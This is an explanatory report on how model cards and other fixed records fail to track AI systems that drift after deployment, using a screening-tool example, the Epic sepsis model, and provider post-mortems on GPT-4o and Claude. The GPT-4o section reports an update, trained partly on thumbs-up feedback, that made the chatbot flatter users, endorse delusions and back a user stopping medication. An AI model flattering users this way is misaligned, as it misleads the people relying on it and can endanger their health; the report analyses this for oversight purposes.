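# Limits of schema-based oversight for AI systems that learn, drift and evolve after deployment

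## What a fixed record holds and how a deployed system changes

Schema-based oversight is the supervision of AI systems through standard written records. The organisation that builds a system fills in a form about it, and regulators, customers and auditors consult the form before, or instead of, examining the system. These forms include model cards (short summaries of a model and its test results), technical files required by product laws, entries in government registers, and inventories of the components in a piece of software. In *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) see these forms as a modern version of the environmental impact statement, which US law introduced in 1970 for engineering and construction projects. A finished dam stays much as its statement described it, but an AI system may behave differently a month after its maker wrote the record, because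 the world has changed, the maker has altered the service, or the system has learned from use.

A schema is a fixed list of fields, with rules for what each may contain. A record is a copy of the schema filled in for one AI system, and every record of a given kind must follow the same schema. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* defines a model card as a structured report of a model's technical characteristics and its test results for the intended uses. Other schemas are narrower, such as the one that *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) proposes for the ways people supervise a system. Its seven fields are the method, its timing and type, the risks it reduces, the part humans play, the conditions it needs, the ways it can fail, and the plan for reviewing it.

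An invented screening tool might have this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Chest X-ray screening tool |
| Version | 2.1 |
| Intended use | Flags X-rays of adults for a second look by a radiologist |
| Test results | Sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.90 (March 2025) |
| Known limits | No tests on children |

Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it leaves alone.

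Such records are useful because they all follow the same format. A hospital can compare two tools on the same numbers. A regulator can search a register for every tool that has not been tested on children. If a tool fails, its record shows what the maker claimed and for which use, which helps settle who is responsible. A computer can reject a record with an empty test field before any official reads it. Free text allows much less of this. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes AI documentation as scattered across white papers, code repositories, model cards and blog posts, and argues that regulators cannot reliably assess safety without consistent reporting.

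### Where change comes from

A system's behaviour at time t is a probability of outputs:

P(o | x, c(t), s(t))

Here x is the input, o is the output, c(t) is the configuration and s(t) is whatever the system has stored from earlier use. The expression is a probability because many systems, including chatbots, can answer the same request in different ways. The configuration includes the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. It also includes the system layer, which is everything around the weights that shapes behaviour, such as system prompts (standing instructions to the model), filters, routing between models, document retrieval and tools. Behavioural change is any change over time in what a deployed system does with the same or similar requests.

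Whether an output is any good depends on the world as well. Let y be the ground truth, meaning the correct answer or real outcome against which people judge the output. Inputs and correct answers arrive together with a joint probability, which Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, split into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

A test at time t₀ scores the system with configuration c(t₀) and state s(t₀) on a sample of the world as it was at t₀. The record summarizes that score. Someone who reads the record at a later time t uses it to estimate how the system performs at t, though both the system and the world may have changed.

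Data drift is a change in P(x), the distribution of inputs a system receives, compared with the inputs its makers built or tested it on. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives the example of shoppers who buy differently from season to season while fraudsters keep to their old methods. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of a working group at the UK medicines regulator. It cites a less obvious case from an evaluation of a breast-screening system. A software update to the mammography machine subtly altered the images, so the unchanged model could give the same patient a different answer, and the recall rate tripled.

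That was a locked model, one whose parameters do not change in use. The FDA's definition also requires the same output every time for the same input, so a chatbot with fixed weights may not qualify. Under either definition, the scanner, the patients and the disease can still change while the model stays fixed.

Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the relation between inputs and correct outputs, so that a previously correct answer becomes wrong. If medical authorities lower the blood-sugar threshold for diabetes, a patient whom a model correctly called healthy last year may count as a missed case this year with the same blood sugar. Some use the term more broadly. Lu and colleagues apply it to any change in P(x, y), while Rotalinti and colleagues also include a manufacturer's decision to move the alert threshold. The narrow sense is more useful for oversight because concept drift and data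 drift call for different evidence. Inputs alone can reveal data drift, though many such shifts are harmless (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025, *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*). Confirming concept drift requires finding out what the correct answers are now.

The remaining sources of change lie inside the service. A provider can retrain or replace the weights, and the name that customers use may hide this. A snapshot is one unchanging version of a model, while an alias is a name the provider can point at different versions. Weights & Biases' *model management concepts*, documentation from a company that sells model-tracking software, makes the same distinction. Hyperstack's *Create model alias*, an instruction page from a cloud provider, recommends aliases so that a customer's program can keep calling "chatbot-production" while the name moves to a newly trained version. This is sensible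 for software maintenance because nobody has to rewrite the program, but it also allows a silent update, a change to a deployed system that affects users and that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date.

Changes to the system layer can have just as large an effect and be harder to notice. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) considers products that contain a large language model, such as a clinical research platform with an assistant. Zhou notes that behaviour can change when the product team edits a prompt template or somebody updates the documents that the assistant searches, with no visible change to the host product's code.

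Some systems also change by learning. In what the FDA calls continual learning, a model takes in new data through a defined process and may then give a different output for the same input. A system with fixed weights can also store notes or past conversations and read them back later. This changes s(t), so the system as a whole is not locked even though the model is.

### A worked example: fewer ill people, the same test results

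Suppose the screening tool itself does not change and both numbers in its record are right, but the share of people who have the disease falls from 10% to 2%, or from 100 to 20 in every 1,000.

| Per 1,000 people | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 100 | 20 |
| Ill and flagged (80%) | 80 | 16 |
| Healthy | 900 | 980 |
| Healthy but flagged (10%) | 90 | 98 |
| All alerts | 170 | 114 |
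| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 14% |

The last row follows from a general formula:

correct share = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

A radiologist who used to find disease behind nearly every second alert now finds it behind one in seven. Sensitivity is still 0.80 and specificity still 0.90, so an inspector who checked the record against a fresh test would find no error. Overall accuracy rises slightly, from 89.0% to 89.8%, because the tool is more often right about healthy people than ill ones, and healthy people now make up a larger share of those tested. If the schema had required only accuracy, the tool would appear to have improved.

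Researchers call this kind of change prevalence shift, label shift or prior probability shift, among other names. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines it as a change in P(y), the proportions of ill and healthy people, while P(x | y), the distribution of inputs within each group, stays the same. It overlaps with both data drift and concept drift, because the overall mix of inputs changes and so does P(y | x). An ambiguous image is now more likely to come from a healthy person, even though no doctor has revised a diagnosis.

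Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, illustrate the problem with the same pair of values, 0.80 and 0.90. They also trained neural networks on 30 medical image tasks and tested them first on sets with equal numbers in each class, then on samples in which the largest class was up to ten times the size of the smallest. Without adjustment, accuracy differed by as much as 0.18 between the two tests, and the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alerts that are correct, differed by as much as 0.46. Measures that do not depend on prevalence remained reliable. Of 53 earlier studies they examined that had used the same data, only one explicitly mentioned re-calibration, the adjustment of a model's scores to new conditions. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) still describes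 prevalence shift as something that common development methods address too little.

The calculation assumes that the tool's data on ill people look the same as before, but in practice prevalence rarely changes alone. If prevalence fell because clinics had started to catch obvious cases earlier, the remaining cases might be harder to detect, and sensitivity would fall as well. Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of COVID-19 vaccination, which reduced the number of cases and also changed the relation between infection and death. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) separates change within one hospital from the change that comes with moving a tool to another hospital. The two columns of the table could also describe two hospitals on the same day.

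### Four faults, and how far a better schema helps

The screening record gives no prevalence for the test data and no way to work out the share of correct alerts at any other prevalence. Adding a field for test prevalence would be a fairly easy fix. A hospital could then use the formula above with its own prevalence and see the 14% before buying the tool. Godau and colleagues propose a similar method for developers, which needs only an estimate of local prevalence and no new labelled images. Similarly, a field for the scanner's software version would address the mammography case. Complex systems are harder to document this way. Mehta and colleagues discuss BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta that combined several models and safety classifiers, and argue that a model card for every classifier would still give no useful account of the whole, because each part's performance depends on the others.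 The schema for such a system needs fields for the combined system and for tests of it. In practice, though, model cards may be getting less detailed. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the card of a derived model is on average about half as long as its parent's.

A record can also have the right field but an out-of-date value. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, notes that this happens quickly when developers write documentation by hand at the end of a project and the data, code and settings then change. A schema can require a date for every measurement and a deadline for the developer to repeat it, and software can flag overdue records. This only partly solves the problem, because the developer still has to repeat the measurement. Even an updated record may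 be too general to help. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that a general comparison of two versions gives a user little information about how the update affects the particular decision they are making.

Binding is a checkable link between a record and the exact system in service. When binding fails, every value in the record may be correct and recent but describe a different model. A schema can supply half of the link by requiring a snapshot identifier instead of an alias or, better, a hash, which is a short code computed from the model's files that changes if any file changes. For the other half, someone with access to the running service must recompute the hash and compare. A hash of the weights also leaves out the system layer, so a provider could change the system prompt and still pass the check.

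A better schema helps least with behaviour that nobody foresaw, because its designers can only ask about things they have thought of. Manheim and Homewood's schema has a field for failure modes, but whoever fills it in will list the ones they know. People who watch the system at work, or users who complain, have to notice the new behaviour first. It can then be recorded in an open field for incidents, and the next edition of the schema can include a specific question about it.

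A schema can describe a changing system because its fields are fixed but its values can change. Mehta and colleagues criticise model cards for relying on a picture of performance at one moment, but the remedy they discuss, the Reward Report, is also a structured form. It has sections for the intended objective and the institutions around the system, and a changelog for every later alteration. The screening record could likewise hold a monthly row with the number of alerts and the number that further examination confirmed. Anyone who opened it would then see the fall from 80 confirmed alerts in 170 to 16 in 114.

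Filling in that row is hard. The hospital learns which alerts led to a diagnosis, sometimes only months later, while the manufacturer has the expertise to judge the pattern but may never see the patients. This work is usually called post-market monitoring, the collection and review of evidence about a product's performance after it goes on sale or into use. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) calls it an unsolved challenge even for models that only make predictions. For a chatbot, an outsider can at least send a probe set, a fixed collection of test requests, every week and compare the answers. This reveals a change in c(t) or s(t) if the requests happen to touch it, but it cannot show a change in who is using the system. The design of a schema therefore matters less than who measures, what they measure and when, which a schema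 can request but cannot ensure. Manheim and Homewood's review field covers how and when a review takes place, but not who carries it out.

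## A hospital sepsis alert whose model stayed the same

Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but clinicians often cannot tell at first who has it. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from data already in the record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

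The first version was a penalized logistic regression, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. A model of this kind multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a risk:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

The x values are the patient's data, such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and medication. The b values are the weights, and the penalty keeps them small so that the model relies less on chance patterns in its training data. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that Epic developed the model on records from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The weights then stayed fixed, which made it a locked model.

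The software recalculates each patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. The University of Michigan's hospital set the threshold at 6, and many others chose 5 or 6, according to Karandeep Singh, who headed its clinical AI committee, in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

### Poor results at a new hospital

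In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Singh and other Michigan researchers published a test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They reviewed 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). They used a definition of sepsis close to the federal health agencies' own and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened.

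The Michigan team's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* also reports 2,552 cases of sepsis, a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. The model therefore flagged about 840 of the hospitalizations with sepsis and about 6,100 of those without, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

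In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reports Epic's reply that the researchers had set the threshold too low. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but the model would then have missed more than the two-thirds of cases it was already missing. The objection does not apply to the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

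In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh instead attributes the gap to the two sides' different definitions of sepsis onset and timing, without accusing Epic of a faulty analysis. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and placed the onset at the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built on that target can score well by detecting a doctor's existing suspicion, especially since the first version also used antibiotics as an input. A 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues supports this reading. When they counted only predictions made before treatment began, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026).

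None of this is evidence of drift, because the Michigan team compared one hospital's patients with figures from elsewhere that used a different definition. Performance can vary just as much between hospitals in the same years. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study that looked for the reasons for such variation in more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. Some drift may have occurred between 2015 and 2018, but detecting it would have required repeated tests at one hospital with one definition.

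The model's measured accuracy depends heavily on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues tested a later version on 198,494 encounters and, with the same patients and scores, obtained an AUC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three established definitions they used. This problem comes from a missing field, and a better schema could largely fix it by requiring every accuracy figure to come with the definition of the disease, the rule for dating its onset and the hospitals that supplied the data. A buyer would still need to test the model locally, but would know what the vendor had measured.

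### More alerts in spring 2020

Before the Michigan results appeared, the hospital had already had a different problem with the same model. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020 in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. They used a threshold of 6 throughout, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals by the week of the first COVID-19 case.

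| Start of week, in days from first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many relatively healthy patients and so raised the share with an alert. But cancellations alone cannot explain the increase. Even if none of the patients who stayed away would have had an alert, the share would have risen to only 14% (953 of 6,634). The number of alerts also rose by 43%, so the patients who remained or arrived must have had data that produced higher scores. That could mean that they were sicker, that the scores had become misleading, or both. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct.

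Nurses at Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain the decision in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They call the alerts spurious and write that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of them chaired the committee that made the decision, so the account is first-hand.

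Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients with fever used to have bacterial sepsis, and that the pandemic brings in another 100 whose fever comes from the virus alone. Now only 20 of every 200 patients with fever have sepsis, but the model still gives fever the same weight. This change in how strongly fever predicts sepsis is concept drift. There is also data drift, because the mix of inputs has changed.

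The explanation is plausible, but neither the letter nor the count of alerts includes an accuracy figure for those weeks. A correct alert is also hard to define. A patient whose organs are failing because of COVID-19 may meet a general definition of sepsis, but Wong and colleagues note that many hospitals had built their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis. An alert could therefore be correct by the general definition and still be of little use to the nurse who received it.

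Two of the four faults appear together here. The recorded accuracy had probably gone out of date, for a reason nobody filling in a form in 2018 could have named. A deadline for repeating the test would have helped only if it was very short, because the share of patients with an alert more than doubled in three weeks. A daily count of alerts would have worked better, since it needs no diagnosis and began to rise across the 24 hospitals in the third week.

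The pandemic was an extreme case, but Finlayson and colleagues include a 14-question checklist that covers more ordinary ones. An update to the record software can redefine a variable that a model uses. The spread of statins made heart disease models less accurate. Higher payments for treating sepsis led hospitals to document more of it, so a model's measured accuracy could change at a hospital that uses billing codes as ground truth, even if the patients stay the same. Under the checklist, a hospital committee tracks changes in equipment and data, and clinicians report when a model's output conflicts with their judgement.

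### How a useful alert can look wrong

A hospital can check the model's accuracy over time by comparing past alerts with the diagnoses that followed, but staff who receive an alert may treat the patient and prevent the predicted event. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls such actions confounding medical interventions, because they alter the outcomes later used to judge the model.

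Take 1,000 invented patients, of whom 100 will develop sepsis unless someone treats them early. The model flags 60 of these 100 and 180 of the others. A quarter of its alerts are correct, and its sensitivity is 60%. Staff now treat everyone with an alert, and 30 of the 60 never develop sepsis. The hospital's data show 30 correct alerts out of 240, or 12.5%, and a sensitivity of 30 in 70, or 43%. If staff had saved all 60, both figures would be zero. In general, when treatment prevents a share r of the outcomes behind correct alerts, the measured share of correct alerts is

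measured share = (1 − r) × true share

Retraining the model on these data would make matters worse, because the model would then give lower scores to the kind of patient the alerts had helped. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes this danger and discusses a possible remedy, a model that estimates what would happen to a patient under a specified treatment. Developers would ideally build such a model from randomized trials, but they can also use ordinary patient records if they adjust for the reasons some patients received the treatment and others did not.

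Sepsis data can also err in the opposite direction. A common research definition counts a patient as having a suspected infection if a clinician orders a culture and gives antibiotics, and an alert may prompt the clinician to do both. If the patient's organs are failing for some other reason, a false alert then enters the data as a correct one. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results for the second version of the model. They offer some reassurance that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the hospitals introduced that version, but prevented cases and falsely confirmed ones could have offset each other.

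The same difficulty affects the evidence that the alerts help patients. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests Epic's model improves outcomes, a before-and-after comparison by Cull and colleagues in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44%. That study identified sepsis from billing codes, so if staff began looking harder for sepsis and found milder cases, the death rate among recorded cases would fall even if the alerts saved nobody.

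A hospital can avoid these distortions by running the model silently. Dutta and colleagues did this at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston from March to August 2024. The software stored its scores without showing them to clinicians, so the scores could not influence treatment. The researchers calculated the AUC for each week and detected no drift. A silent test must end when the hospital starts using the alerts, which is when the distortions begin. The four health systems in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues could not silence both versions for a fair comparison because they already depended on the alerts for patient care.

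### Accuracy and input statistics in chest X-rays

If later diagnoses are slow or unreliable, a hospital can instead monitor a model's inputs and outputs for changes. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. They used a classifier for 14 kinds of abnormality and 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived.

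They compared accuracy, again measured as an AUC, with methods that need no diagnosis. One used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and tested whether recent lists plausibly came from the same distribution as older ones. Another applied the same kind of test to the classifier's outputs, and a third combined the two.

The AUC barely moved during the first wave of COVID-19. The combined method detected the arrival of the disease and the end of the wave, though with a delay. Its sensitivity depended on the kind of change. When the researchers artificially altered the mix of patients, the method detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in patients over 65 had to reach 30% before the result was significant. The researchers could not explain the difference. The tests need many images, so a small clinic might wait months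 to collect enough.

The steady AUC may mean that the classifier performed well on the new patients, so the statistical alarm was correct but had little clinical importance. Or the average over 14 abnormalities may have hidden a decline in a few of them. In an artificial test that changed the mix of hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for single abnormalities were more sensitive. A record that reports only an overall AUC would not show such a decline, even if someone updated it every week.

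Kore and colleagues propose treating an alarm as a reason to pay for new expert labels and measure accuracy again, which seems right. The alarm shows that the data differ, but not whether patients are worse off. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* discusses their work and examines what action is justified when different signals disagree. More worrying, some failures produce no detectable shift, as Leest and colleagues point out. If the same number of patients had arrived with the same fevers in 2020 and only the cause had changed, a test of the inputs would have found no shift.

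### A separate model at every hospital

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted sum, and a hospital can train it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan, which had by then resumed using the original model's alerts. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, and was higher at every site.

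False alerts remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct, depending on the health system. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

The new version also seems to depend less on what doctors already suspect. At Mass General Brigham, its AUC under the definition used for training did not fall when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics. But it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. So part of its success may still come from patients someone was already worried about.

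In August 2025 Epic counted 95 health care organizations on the second version, while more than 100 still used the first. Careful tests at a few large academic centres may give too favourable a picture of ordinary practice. Wong, Currey and colleagues observe that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients, and a hospital that never measured accuracy at the start has no baseline for detecting a decline. Even a hospital with a baseline may have to wait for patient outcomes before it can detect one. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests a quicker substitute, such as checking a model that predicts 30-day survival against survival at five days. This shortens the wait, but treatment still affects the outcomes being measured.

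Local training also introduces the binding fault. The original model avoided it because its weights were static, so the name and version were enough to identify the model. "Version 2" identifies a design and a list of inputs, but the trained parameters differ between hospitals. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a score of 20 would be above the threshold at Michigan and well below it at Emory. Epic's record cannot describe both models with a single set of results, so each hospital needs its own record that identifies the trained model, the patients used to train it and the threshold in use.

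## Two provider accounts of chatbots that changed under the same name

People who use a chatbot hosted on its provider's servers often cannot find out which model they are using, whereas a hospital that trains its own sepsis model can. In 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each published a post-mortem (a report on what went wrong) after a chatbot's behaviour had changed while its name stayed the same. OpenAI had deliberately altered a model and found that it now flattered people. Anthropic had introduced faults into the servers that run its models, which unintentionally made some answers worse. Outsiders could not have gathered most of the details in these reports, and they cannot check the internal figures.

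### An update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the model's sycophancy. OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By then, it had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, all under the name GPT-4o.

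OpenAI began rolling out the faulty update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and, as VentureBeat (2025) reported, supported delusions and destructive plans. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had backed their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

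OpenAI had trained the update partly by reinforcement learning. In this method the model writes answers to a request, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind of answer more likely. In simplified form, the total reward is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is the score from one signal, such as correctness or safety, and each w is the weight the developer gives it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery, or sycophancy, in check.

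Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest answer about a bad business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and user feedback 0.2, the honest answer scores 0.74 overall and the flattering one 0.66. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. Training then favours the flattering answer, even though neither signal has changed how it scores the two answers.

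The update also changed how the model used fresher data and memory, the information ChatGPT keeps about a user. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It called this an early assessment and published no measurements separating the effects of the changes.

### Good test results and uneasy testers

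Before release, the model was tested offline on fixed sets of questions. The results generally looked good, including those for behaviour. People also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Safety tests focused on harm by malicious users but also covered topics such as suicide and health.

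OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length. Some said this model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but their testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good quantitative results. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy, although the company knew about the risk. Its staff had discussed it for some time, its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, and its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, discourages flattery.

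The A/B test was a weak substitute because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback used in training. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in both training and the test. The sepsis alerts had a related problem because clinicians' responses to the alerts changed the outcomes that hospitals used to evaluate the alerts. The expert testers were a more independent check, but they had no figure to compare with the A/B test results.

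### Three faults in the servers behind Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and customers reach it directly or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The company aims for equal quality everywhere, but each kind of chip needs its own software.

The first fault began on 5 August, when some ordinary short requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model went by mistake to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system spread its load accidentally sent more short requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and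 stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September, finished rolling it out on its own platform and Google's by 16 September, and gave 18 September as the date for Amazon's.

A second fault put stray characters into answers. On 25 August Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's chips, which occasionally made the software give a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A reply to a question in English might include a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic did not say what share of requests this fault or the third one affected.

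The third was the hardest to trace. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one at random from the likely ones. On Google's chips, two parts of this calculation used different numerical precision, 16 bits and 32 bits, so they could produce different results for which token was most likely. The software sometimes left that token out of the selection. Anthropic had added a workaround for one form of the problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 (the post-mortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), its engineers corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.

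But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on how many requests the chips processed together and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and undid the change there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported similar problems. It also undid the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though it could not reproduce the fault in that model.

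### Why the complaints took weeks to explain

Users began to complain in early August, but their complaints did not stand out from those a popular service always receives. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes.

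The company's ordinary tests had not picked up the decline. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and it also admits to relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. A small calculation shows how easily a test can miss a fault that affects few requests. Let q be the share of affected requests, a the model's accuracy when everything works and b its accuracy when the fault occurs. A test on the live service would measure

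accuracy = (1 − q) × a + q × b

so the drop is q × (a − b). Anthropic published no values for a and b, but suppose they are 80% and 60%. When q is 0.8%, accuracy falls by 0.16 percentage points. A test with 1,000 questions has a standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, of about 1.3 points. It would take about 250,000 questions to make the drop twice as large as the standard error. Even in the worst hour, when q was 16%, accuracy would have fallen by only 3.2 points.

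About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during the routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A small share of misrouted requests can affect this many people because each person sends many requests. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request. In practice the chances were not independent, because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server. Some people therefore had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other.

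Privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic also had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but staff did not immediately connect the two. A dated, searchable list of every change to the service might have helped, even if only the company could see it.

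### What a model card would have recorded

The two episodes would have left very different marks on a model card, even if someone had updated it the same day.

| Field | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Claude, August and September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | No change | No change |
| Version date | New on 24–25 April, earlier version back on 28–29 April | No change |
| Training | New reward signal on 24–25 April | No change |
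| Standard test results | New figures, generally good | No clear change |
| Sycophancy test | No result to enter | No reason to change |
| System prompt | New on 27 April | No change |
| Serving software and routing | No reported change | New entries on 25–26 and 29 August; routing entry wrong from 5 August |

On 25 April, an up-to-date card for GPT-4o would have described the training correctly and reported good results, but included nothing about flattery. Since OpenAI's own staff had discussed the danger, a schema could have required a sycophancy score, and an empty field might have led someone to ask for the test before launch. A schema could therefore have helped more here than in a case where nobody had imagined the behaviour. The card would still have needed new editions for Sunday's system prompt change and for the return to the old version, making three editions in five days. At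 the time, OpenAI published system cards, its longer safety reports, for big new launches rather than for updates of this kind.

Most model cards have no field for serving software. If Claude's had included one, the late-August entry would have described a correction to how the software chose tokens, because the engineers thought they had installed one. The routing entry would have described the intended routing, and from 5 August it would have been wrong for 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests without anyone at Anthropic knowing.

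This is a binding fault of an awkward kind, because the same name led to two configurations at once. If c is the intended configuration and c′ the faulty one, a user's request met the mixture

(1 − q) × P(o | x, c) + q × P(o | x, c′)

and the record described only the first term. Anthropic's explanation involves no change to the model's weights, so a hash of the weights would presumably have matched throughout. A customer who had chosen a fixed snapshot instead of an alias would have had no protection either. Finding c′ required tests of the answers that the live servers were giving.

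### Claude Code in spring 2026

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, continuous tests on the live service, and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. Less than six months later, Claude Code users began to report worse answers again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces their complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

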